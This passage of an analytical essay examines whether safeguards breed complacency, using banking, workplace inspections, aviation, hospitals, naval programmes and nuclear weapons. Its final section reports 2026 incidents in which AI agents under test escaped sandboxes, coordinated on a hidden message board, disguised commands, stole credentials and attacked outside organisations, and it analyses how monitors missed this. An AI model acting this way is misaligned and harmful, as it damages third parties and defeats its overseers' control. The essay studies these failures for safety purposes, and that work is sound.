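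Uninsured depositors supervised their banks by choosing where to put their money. A bank lost deposits if it had lent out a large share of its assets or held a lot of foreclosed property, and gained them if its owners had more of their own capital at risk. For insured banks these relationships almost disappeared, although capital still made a small difference. This is an example of link (b) in which customers, rather than managers, cut back on supervision.

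The insured banks also took more risk, which is link (c). Relative to the comparison banks, their cash fell by 3.5 percentage points as a share of assets and their capital by 2.6 points, so they had less to absorb a loss. Their deposits grew by about 31 per cent more and their loans by about 25 per cent more. National banks in the same states raised their cash and capital ratios over the period, and Calomiris and Jaremski suggest they may have been responding to lending becoming riskier.

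Most of the extra growth happened where there were profits to be made. Crop prices almost doubled between 1914 and 1919 because of the war, and insured banks expanded fastest in counties that grew the crops whose prices rose most. Once Calomiris and Jaremski allowed for this, the remaining effect of insurance on deposits was only about 11 per cent and could have been due to chance. As in the formal model of a bank with an AI agent, how much risk rose depended on how much profitable activity was available.

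Crop prices fell after 1920, and the insurance funds couldn't cover the failures. All the systems suspended operations during the 1920s, and depositors lost money in every one except Texas's. The depositors had wrongly believed that the funds would protect them, so this case also includes link (d).

However, moral hazard could explain nearly all of this behaviour. A depositor who expected the fund to repay her had no reason to ask whether the bank was well run, even if she strongly suspected it wasn't. A banker who made risky farm loans knew other banks would help pay if the loans failed, whatever he thought of the state's examiners. The mistaken belief was about who would pay after a failure, while the claim about oversight is about whether anyone will prevent one. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare banks with the same insurance whose customers had different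 opinions of the examiners.

Kansas let its banks choose whether to join its deposit insurance scheme, and the effects there were mostly weaker than in Nebraska and South Dakota, where membership was compulsory. In 1908 the Kansas banks that stayed out already had more capital than those that joined, at 25 per cent of assets compared with 22 per cent. By 1920 the figures were 17 per cent for non-members and 13 per cent for members. Optional insurance may attract the bankers who most want to take risks, so the gap between members and non-members could overstate what joining did to a typical bank.

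Calomiris and Jaremski mention a contrary study by Felipe Aldunate, who compared three pairs of states one year before and one year after insurance began. He found faster deposit growth but no effect on risk-taking or failures. Calomiris and Jaremski attribute his different result to his smaller sample.

Car insurance shows the same mechanism. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) studied US states from 1970 to 1998, as many of them made insurance compulsory, and found that insurance led to more traffic deaths. Insurance doesn't make a crash easier to survive, so a feeling of physical safety can't be the reason. Together with Cohen's study of seat belts, this suggests that American drivers respond more to someone else paying for the damage than to wearing a belt.

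### Workplace inspections

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state safety regulator had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that it had not inspected. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent more at the inspected workplaces (95 per cent confidence interval about 2 to 18 per cent), and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. This suggests that if the inspections made employers complacent, the effect was too small to cancel their benefits.

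The study was less of an experiment than its title suggests. According to a US Department of Labor review with the same title, the researchers didn't know which other firms had been in the draw, so they had to find matches by industry, region and size. The department therefore rated the causal evidence as moderate.

The same researchers later studied a true lottery, in which the federal regulator chose at random which of 13,251 unusually hazardous workplaces to inspect in a given year between 2001 and 2010. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, published by Arnold Ventures, which supported the work, reports that serious injuries fell by 3 per cent at the workplaces chosen, or 4 per cent at those that inspectors actually visited. The result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Inspectors visited some of the other workplaces within the next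 three years anyway, which would make the difference look smaller.

An inspection cost the regulator about $3,400 and prevented about 0.8 serious injuries on average, or roughly one for every $4,250. That looks like good value, and any complacency that followed was too small to measurably raise injuries. But neither study tested the effect of confidence. Inspectors find hazards and threaten fines, so a visit might leave an employer less confident. A closer test would be to follow workplaces that passed with no faults and see whether they then cut their own safety checks.

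### Airline near misses and rocket launches

The near-miss experiments suggested that people who escape by luck become more comfortable with danger. In a 2016 paper, *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley looked for something similar in the records of US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines' safety improved after their own accidents, other companies' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

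This fits the experiments in which people took precautions only if they saw a near miss as a disaster that almost happened. It is weaker evidence in one respect, because an airline that fails to improve has not necessarily taken on more risk. The researchers also had no record of what airline managers thought about the events. But it shows that airlines can miss lessons in their own records, even in a very safe and heavily regulated industry.

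Madsen and Vinit Desai had earlier studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit, in *Failing to Learn?* (2010). They tested whether each organisation's past successes or its past failures did more to improve later launches. Organisations learned more from failure and forgot those lessons more slowly.

An organisation may therefore learn less from a long run of successes than its managers suppose. Complacency is one possible reason. A simpler one is that engineers can usually trace a failed launch to a particular part and redesign it, while a successful launch gives them much less idea where the next fault lies. An organisation could therefore learn more from its failures even without complacency.

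### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a dose before a patient gets it. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues tested whether this works at a children's hospital in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021). Observers watched 298 nurses give more than 5,000 doses. Another researcher, who didn't know which doses had been double-checked, then compared the observers' records with the patients' files to find errors.

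The rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did a second check on more than nine in ten of these, but only 36 checks, or 1 per cent, were independent. In nearly all the rest, the first nurse told the second nurse something that could influence the result, such as the calculated dose. Errors were not significantly less common after a completed check than after an incomplete one or none. But the comparison group was small, and the results are compatible with a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error.

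When double-checking was optional and nurses chose to do it, the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower. They may have checked more attentively because they had a reason to, or they may have chosen to check in situations that differed in other ways. Because the checks weren't assigned at random, the data don't show which explanation is right.

The hospital's own compliance figures would have looked excellent, and a manager who relied on them would have greatly overestimated how many independent checks were done. This supports the idea that formal oversight can conceal weak supervision. The Berlin experiments on shared monitoring found that people took less care because a colleague would be checking, but the hospital evidence doesn't show that the first nurse did so.

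### When offsets are large

| Protection | Gain from taking more risk | Who bears much of the added harm | Estimated offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer race cars | Large: places and prize money | Drivers, pit crews and spectators | About a fifth in Sobel and Nesbit; all of it in the Formula One study |
| Seat belts | Small: a slightly faster trip | The driver, passengers and other road users | No clear effect in Cohen and Einav |
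| Deposit insurance | Large during the crop boom | Other banks, then depositors | Insured systems suffered especially high losses |
| Child-resistant caps | Small: a little convenience | Children | Disputed |

Visible protection alone doesn't lead people to take enough extra risk to offset much of its benefit. Motorists feel their seat belts on every journey, yet seem to drive much as they did before wearing them. Racing drivers differ because they can gain much more from a riskier move. Ordinary motorists have little use for extra speed in traffic, and speed limits and other cars restrict how fast they can go.

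The banking case suggests that offsets also grow when others bear the loss. Racing drivers risk their own death or injury, and in the NASCAR data they offset only part of the safety gained from the equipment. Insured banks could pass much of their losses to the fund, and they were in worse condition than their uninsured neighbours when the boom ended. How soon people discover that they have taken too much risk probably matters too. A driver may find out in seconds, while the banks had several years of rising crop prices before their loans went bad.

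These conditions are hypotheses, because they come from comparing a few very different cases after the results were known. The Formula One result fits them poorly, since those drivers bore the danger themselves and still seem to have offset the whole safety benefit by taking more risk. If the conditions are roughly right, the managers of the chemical plant are more like the insured bankers than like a motorist in a seat belt, because they can sell all the extra output and much of the harm from a fire would fall on their workers and the town downwind.

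## Studies of organisations that stay watchful

Most of the evidence so far concerns people who relaxed, or might have relaxed, because they felt protected. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, instead looked for organisations that did dangerous work every day with very few serious failures, and asked how they managed it. If an organisation can trust its oversight for decades without letting it weaken, then managers can resist links (b) and (c), the tendencies for confidence to lead to less supervision and more risk.

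### Carrier decks and control rooms

The group first studied air traffic control, the electricity grid run by Pacific Gas & Electric, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. It later added the company's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The researchers mostly watched people work and asked them questions. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, describe following two carriers, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise, from training off California to the South China Sea.

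The researchers were surprised by how little the aircraft carrier's flight deck depended on rank. Even the most junior sailor has a duty to stop flight operations if something looks dangerous, and nobody punishes a sailor who turns out to be wrong. People also check one another constantly. A landing aircraft catches one of several cables stretched across the deck, which are attached to four independent engines in different compartments. A separate team sets each engine by hand to suit the aircraft, and up to a dozen people around the ship may be listening to the settings, ready to react to anything unexpected.

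In April 1987 the Enterprise made its 250,000th such landing. Those landings required about a million engine settings, and the ship had no record of losing an aircraft because of a wrong one. Experienced crew thought the whole fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years. But crews did not record errors that someone corrected in time, so nobody could say how often the first setting was wrong or how much the extra listeners helped.

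Rochlin and colleagues thought that stability and routine make organisations complacent, and that aircraft carriers avoid this partly because they are never stable. Almost the entire crew changes about every forty months, so everyone is teaching or learning, and newcomers question established habits. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers had no carrier with a settled crew for comparison.

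In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld listed five habits of organisations that stay watchful, beginning with "preoccupation with failure". This means treating a small lapse as a possible symptom of something larger, rewarding people who report their own mistakes, and distrusting long quiet periods. Weick and his colleagues retell how a sailor on the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The carrier's airborne planes were sent to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the sailor was honoured at a ceremony the next day. At the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, Paul Schulman found staff who assumed that the plant could still fail in ways nobody had experienced or worked out.

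People with these habits would be less likely to mistake an empty incident log for proof of safety, but the habits take time and money. When the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's training period to save money, the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, and Rochlin and colleagues saw the risks to people and equipment rise. They also described the Navy as a "can-do" organisation that is reluctant to admit it isn't ready, so commanders may not hear that a cut has gone too far.

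The research covered only part of what a carrier does. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on this work, points out that flight operations do not necessarily represent the whole ship, which also has to navigate, handle weapons and feed thousands of people. During the research, the Enterprise ran aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego, through a navigation error, despite the excellent habits on its flight deck. Rochlin and colleagues suggest that a demanding exercise may have been partly to blame.

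### SUBSAFE

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, has a longer record. On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, whose office set the programme's technical requirements, gave the Navy's account to a committee of Congress in 2003. The exact cause is unknown, but the Navy believes a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. The reactor shut down, and ice probably blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the submarine up.

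Thresher had about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During the submarine's last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship, and found that 14 per cent were substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the 3,000 joints would have been substandard.

The Navy created SUBSAFE within months of losing the submarine Thresher. The programme covers only the parts that keep water out or help a flooding submarine recover. To certify a submarine, the builders must produce a record for each critical part of a measurement or test that someone else can verify. An engineer's assurance is not enough. Anyone who later opens a certified system must document what they disturbed and how they restored it. Auditors examine both the submarines and the organisations that build and repair them. Staff attend annual training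 that reviews the loss of Thresher and other failures.

The programme also separates authority, so the manager responsible for cost and schedule can't waive a technical requirement. An independent technical authority decides what is acceptable, and a separate safety office checks that people comply. This acts directly on link (b), because a manager who feels confident or is behind schedule has no power to drop a check.

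According to Sullivan, the Navy lost sixteen submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963. It has since lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Clarke Orzalli, a retired admiral who chaired the SUBSAFE oversight committee, wrote that no certified submarine was lost in the programme's first 50 years.

Luck is unlikely to explain why the U.S. Navy has lost so few submarines since Thresher. The Navy's *USS Thresher SSN 593* counts Thresher as the third peacetime loss since the Second World War, or about one every six years. At that rate, the Navy would have lost about eight more submarines in the next 50 years. But the Navy also changed its designs and operating procedures after Thresher, and it had no comparable fleet without SUBSAFE, so its record isn't enough to determine how much the audits, the separated authority or the training contributed.

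Sullivan's most useful evidence on complacency comes from a period when the programme weakened. In the mid-1980s, after two decades without losing a certified submarine, audits found faults in certified systems, and the Navy asked a group of senior engineers to investigate. They found that past success had produced an unacceptable level of complacency and that people had begun to treat standards as goals rather than firm requirements. Even this programme did not prevent complacency, but it had people whose job was to look for it, and they found it before a certified submarine sank.

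### Perrow and Sagan

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that watchfulness could be enough in some industries. He developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his summary of the accident: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". In his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that accidents are inevitable in systems with both *interactive complexity* and *tight coupling*. Interactive complexity means that small failures can combine in ways that nobody planned for or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means that trouble spreads before anyone can intervene.

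Adding safeguards may not help, because they make the system more complex. In 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow's argument does not depend on overconfidence. If he is right, even operators who worry constantly about failure will sometimes miss the combination of faults that causes an accident.

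Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. No weapon had detonated by accident, but Sagan found many near-accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At another base, in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

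In another case, the Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, as a backup, so that the crew could report whether a loss of contact meant an attack. In 1968 a bomber on this duty crashed a few miles from the base with four nuclear bombs aboard. If it had hit the radar, the backup itself might have caused what looked like the start of a war.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that readers can interpret Sagan's cases as evidence of luck or of robust defences. The bear incident is hard to classify because the alarm failed but the officer, the last defence, succeeded. Deciding between luck and robustness would require knowing how often such a defence fails, which can't be estimated from a handful of near-accidents.

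### When a second check adds little

Sagan returned to backups in his 2004 paper on nuclear guards, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. The usual case for backups assumes they fail independently. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Jonathan Bendor's example of a car with two brake circuits that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in a hundred.

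Suppose a company has two checks that each miss 10 per cent of dangerous events. Out of 1,000 events, the first misses 100. If the second is independent, it misses 10 of those, so 1 per cent of the events go undetected. But if the second checker relies on the first and misses 90 of the 100, 9 per cent go undetected.

Measuring each check separately might not reveal that both miss many of the same events. If two checkers each miss 100 of 1,000 events, and 90 of those events are missed by both, each checker still has a miss rate of 10 per cent. Managers who multiply the two rates will expect 10 events to escape both checks, when 90 will.

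The second check still helps, since one check alone would let 100 events through. However, the company loses this benefit if it expands its dangerous activity by just 11 per cent. If the checks were independent, it could expand that activity tenfold before 100 events got through.

Sagan described three ways in which redundancy can do harm. The first is a *common cause of failure*, a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once. His example is an aircraft on which 40 per cent of engine failures destroy the other engines, perhaps through fire. Suppose, unrealistically, that each engine fails on one flight in 100, and that the aircraft crashes only if it loses every engine. It then crashes on 1 per cent of flights if it has one engine, 0.8 per cent if it has two and 1.2 per cent if it has three. The second is shirking by watchers who rely on each other, as people did in the Berlin experiments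 on shared monitoring. The third is risk compensation, and Sagan's main example is NASA's decision to launch the shuttle Challenger in the cold, trusting a second seal to hold if the first failed.

The harm from shirking depends heavily on the numbers assumed. Sagan assumed that a lone guard is 75 per cent effective and that each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Matthew Bunn kept the starting figure but assumed that each added guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by a proportion rather than by a set number of points. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

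| Guards | Each addition takes off 15 points | Each addition takes off 15% | Each addition takes off 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn knew of no public data showing which column is closest to the truth, though he thought mock attacks could provide some. He also described an effect that runs against link (b), in which confidence in a safeguard can increase the effort people put into it. Guards at some American nuclear plants had said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. Guards who believed their side could win might be more willing to fight.

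Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three routes. Common causes, modelled as terrorists infiltrating a growing guard force, eventually made security worse. Shirking alone wasted guards but did not reduce security. Compensation alone did not reduce security either, because the authorities opened more risky sites only while they felt secure. However, compensation used up the safety margin, which left the system more vulnerable to infiltrators. The model contains no field data, so these results show what follows from Sagan's ideas rather than how often they apply.

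Other engineers thought Sagan had gone too far. In *Redundancy and nuclear security*, Apostolakis (2004) considered redundancy in Sagan's sense of little relevance to guarding nuclear plants. *The impact of diversity upon common cause failures* shows that deliberately different safeguards could in theory do better than independent ones. In the example of the two checks, a second checker who was especially good at finding what the first overlooked might miss only 5 of the 100 events, so that 0.5 per cent escaped.

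### The dispute over what the good records prove

La Porte answered Sagan in "A Strawman Speaks Up" (1994). He objected that the Berkeley group had never claimed that good organisation could rule out accidents, and had only described how some organisations achieved unusually good records. This narrower claim is easier to defend, but it leaves open whether these organisations' practices caused their records.

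Leveson and colleagues argue that the researchers chose these organisations for their good safety records, so the researchers can't tell whether others with the same habits had accidents. The systems may also have been easier to keep safe than they looked. Air traffic control works well partly because its designers keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct mistakes. A sailor can safely stop a landing on an aircraft carrier because there is usually little other traffic around it. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may fly into the path of another aircraft.

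The conflict between safety and output was also unusually weak, because the researchers studied carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences. Leveson and colleagues make a similar point about SUBSAFE, whose success they call astounding. Flooding always ruins a submarine's mission, and the Navy has no competitors that could put it out of business.

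They are just as critical of Perrow. He classed aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most accident-prone systems, yet both have had few accidents, while mining, which he rated as much less complex, has had many. Perrow admitted that he might have judged the complexity and tight coupling of some systems partly by how often they failed. He also paid too little attention to remedies other than backups, such as replacing a hazardous material or simplifying the design. These remedies remove some of the danger itself, so they depend less on anyone staying alert.

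## What AI companies' incidents and outside reviews show

In July 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Both companies had switched off safeguards used in their public products to measure the models' full capabilities, and relied on the test environment to contain the models. Their reports give dates for many of the warnings staff received and the decisions they made, but include much less about what staff believed, so readers often have to infer link (a).

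### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each was supposed to work alone and offline in a sandbox, but they could fetch software packages from an internal server that was connected to the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on the server in May, and by 26 May some had used it to get online. In July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

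| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed an agent using the improvised message board, and some disallowed internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July incident |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the package server | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
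| 5 July | The server had crashed, and responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control of it | They took it offline, revoked credentials, closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | – | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | – | Agents broke into Hugging Face while the tests continued |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
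| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of credentials | Responders began stopping the tests that day |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials matched those in Hugging Face's investigation | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test entirely |

The decision of 27 June looks most like misplaced confidence. The responders knew that agents were using the server to communicate and move through the network, but still advised that the run could continue. They may have thought the sandbox would hold. But they may also have taken network scanning for normal behaviour in a hacking test, or doubted that they had the authority to stop the run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains no reasoning by employees, and without it outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before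 Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the same decision, but relied on OpenAI's report for the details.

By 5 July, agents had held administrator rights on the package server for nine days, and OpenAI found out only because their traffic crashed the server. The restart came two days later, and just after midnight on 8 July (UTC) agents got back onto the internet through a weakness OpenAI didn't know about. The engineers had responded like the participants in Bahner's second experiment, who became alert to the kind of failure they had seen but no more careful about other kinds. Fixing the known fault was sensible, but restarting was safe only if agents that had just taken over the server would not find another way through it.

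Managers can be overconfident simply because warnings went to someone else, and the people who made that decision lacked information that others in the company had. One team had seen disallowed internet access almost six weeks earlier, and responders had traced activity to the message board on 27 June. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response were still unaware of the board's existence and significance in early July.

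Outside researchers examined the agents' behaviour in much more detail than the company's decisions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and with Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 took part in the attack. The researchers' remit did not include OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes, and they did not see the company's report before publication, so their findings don't confirm OpenAI's account of who knew what. They also acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions.

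They found that agents had disguised some of their commands, always on a small scale, in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the company's logs were more reliable than the transcripts, but a reviewer who depends on these records would then need to know which to trust.

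OpenAI's security monitoring caught a later attack on the day it escalated. On 19 July, agents were attacking the company's own research systems when a tool flagged unusual activity at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including security keys, and took full control of an underlying machine. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the most serious cases within 30 minutes unless they can show that the alarm is false. If responders had followed that rule on 19 July, they would probably have stopped the agents before the secrets were read. The alert also led investigators to the Hugging Face breach, which had ended six days earlier without OpenAI noticing.

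### Where the reasoning monitors were looking

OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that these monitors covered many of its most advanced training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but did not run on the evaluations in the incident. Manheim and Homewood proposed a measure that multiplies coverage, detection and remediation. Coverage of these evaluations was zero, so the product was zero regardless of how accurate the monitors were elsewhere.

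OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) partly explains this choice. The company concentrated its supervision on the training runs and internal deployments that it "considered the highest-risk workloads", because they combined advanced models with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. This is the clearest documented belief in the case, and supervising the work believed to be most dangerous is what calibrated risk acceptance recommends. But a sandboxed hacking test turned out to be much riskier than OpenAI had ranked it. The company also says that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, so it probably ranked the test lower because it trusted the sandbox.

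OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The agents' reasoning contained evidence for the monitors to detect, since it often described what the agents were attacking and why it might be unauthorised. But OpenAI had already used the incident to improve its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour, so their success on a replay is weak evidence of how they would handle something unfamiliar. Paging staff would also have helped only if they had acted. On 27 June, the on-call staff received an alert, traced it correctly and let the run continue.

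Wider coverage might not have been enough either. The message board first appeared in training runs, and OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs. OpenAI later searched the records of one run that had helped produce the main model in the attack. It found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply as training went on.

### Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, beginning in April. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had detected the intrusion.

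These models had internet access without having to defeat a sandbox. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment, which belonged to an outside firm called Irregular, was online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew it. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

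Link (a) is well documented here, since Anthropic believed the environment was offline and wrote this into the instructions. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the environment's setup. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

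A sample is a poor way to find something this rare. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A company that checked a random 1 per cent of those runs would have a 6 per cent chance of including even one of the six, and checking 10 per cent would raise the chance to slightly below half. A sample with none of the six could easily have strengthened Anthropic's belief that the environment was sealed. Checking the network connection once before the tests began would have been less work and more informative.

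The July review was also incomplete because its search missed another set of transcripts in which the model had internet access, Anthropic reported in September. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found all four incidents again and no others as serious.

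That result is reassuring, though less so than the size of the search suggests. Like the planted incidents discussed earlier, the four known incidents test whether the search can find what is there. A search that caught only 47 per cent of such incidents would still have a 5 per cent chance of catching all four. The four may also have been easier to find than any that remain, since Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

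The September assessment also corrected Anthropic's interpretation of its incidents. In July the company had called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend. It had relied on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. After closer study, it concluded that the models had discounted strong evidence that the internet was real, and that it should not have based such strong claims about their beliefs on what they wrote.

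Anthropic also had to revise its hopeful reading of an incident in which an internal research model identified its target as real and stopped its attack. The July report counted this among its reasons for "cautious optimism", while warning that three incidents proved little. Researchers later restarted the model from points in the same run and found that it usually continued the attack. The stop may therefore have been luck, and anyone who had relied on the model to stop itself would have overestimated how likely it was to do so.

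Anthropic then tested which of its safeguards would have caught the three original incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three incidents, and the filters on autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two. But new monitors that read the models' reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which the company found the most concerning. The monitor accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated and so concluded that there was no real harm. The same bad argument led the model to proceed and the monitor to miss the problem, which is the kind of shared failure Sagan warned about.

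Harmless-looking incidents can go unnoticed for a long time, as a smaller case shows. In October, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions by Claude on real websites. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), in July one model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip did little damage because the website treated it as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

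### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low. In October, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the company's safeguards and alignment training.

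If METR is right, low residual risk in July was not evidence that oversight would be adequate for a more capable model. If a factory has few fires because it stores little fuel, a manager who credits the alarms will be unprepared when more fuel arrives. Similarly, Anthropic could have been right about the risk in July and still have been too confident in what its oversight would catch later.

METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher level of risk. From examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR had the impression that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would therefore probably have overestimated the monitoring. METR's judgement is partly a matter of opinion, since nobody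 has measured what share of dangerous actions Anthropic's monitoring catches.

### Confidence and the other explanations

| Decision | What the company has said about its belief | What readers must infer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI left these tests without reasoning monitors | It considered other work the highest-risk, and had tested the sandbox | That trust in the sandbox caused the omission |
| OpenAI let the run continue on 27 June | Little beyond the advice itself | That responders thought the agents were contained |
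| OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July | The message board's significance was not apparent to response leaders | That they thought the repairs were sufficient |
| Anthropic ran models without cyber safeguards and mostly without live monitoring | It believed the environment was offline | That doubt would have led it to monitor more closely |

In these cases, both companies had failed to extend supervision to work they thought was contained. Neither reported that it had grown confident and then cut its supervision. Failing to extend supervision is a weaker form of link (b) than the chemical plant's shorter patrols, and it is harder to spot because there is no earlier budget or rota to compare with.

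Unknown software flaws explain the first escape from OpenAI's sandbox well. A company can test a sandbox carefully and still miss a flaw that nobody has discovered, so the first escape doesn't show that anyone was careless. The explanation is weaker for what happened after late May, when a team saw disallowed internet access. From then on, the company had evidence that containment had failed, even if it didn't yet know every route agents could use.

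The configuration error at Anthropic and Irregular explains why the connection was open, but not why it stayed open for months. Anthropic says that careful checks of every route to the internet and real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Each firm may have assumed that the other had made sure the environment was sealed, which would be diffusion of responsibility, but the published accounts mention only a misunderstanding.

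Both companies also removed safeguards on purpose, because developers need to know how dangerous a model could be without them, and a test with all the filters on measures the filters as well as the model. OpenAI later found that this choice made a large difference, since the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software that surround its public product.

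This is the closest the incidents come to link (c). The companies were willing to run more dangerous models because they expected the test environment to contain them. Anthropic says that running such tests without safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", which is reasonable as long as someone checks the containment. A filter that blocks a model's actions changes the test result, but the need for an accurate measurement can't explain the lack of monitoring. A monitor that only reads the transcript and alerts a person doesn't affect the result unless that person steps in.

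The tests created some of the danger. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those may have been impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent came from this group, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. Agents that could not finish a task legitimately looked for other ways to do it. Removing any impossible tasks might have prevented much of the trouble, even if nobody's opinion of the sandbox had changed.

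Pressure to release models is the strongest alternative explanation to confidence. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report, describes two employees who emailed top executives about security months before the incident. The executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. Rasmussen described this kind of pressure, which can affect decisions even when people don't believe the safeguards are good.

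The emails also show that not everyone at OpenAI was confident. Executives who had heard the warning may have thought the employees were wrong, which would be overconfidence, or may have suspected they were right but judged the schedule more important, which would be a deliberate gamble. The reply about deadlines is compatible with both, but it makes a gamble seem more plausible than OpenAI's own report does. In that report, OpenAI describes the controls as a balance between security and usefulness based on what it understood about the threat.

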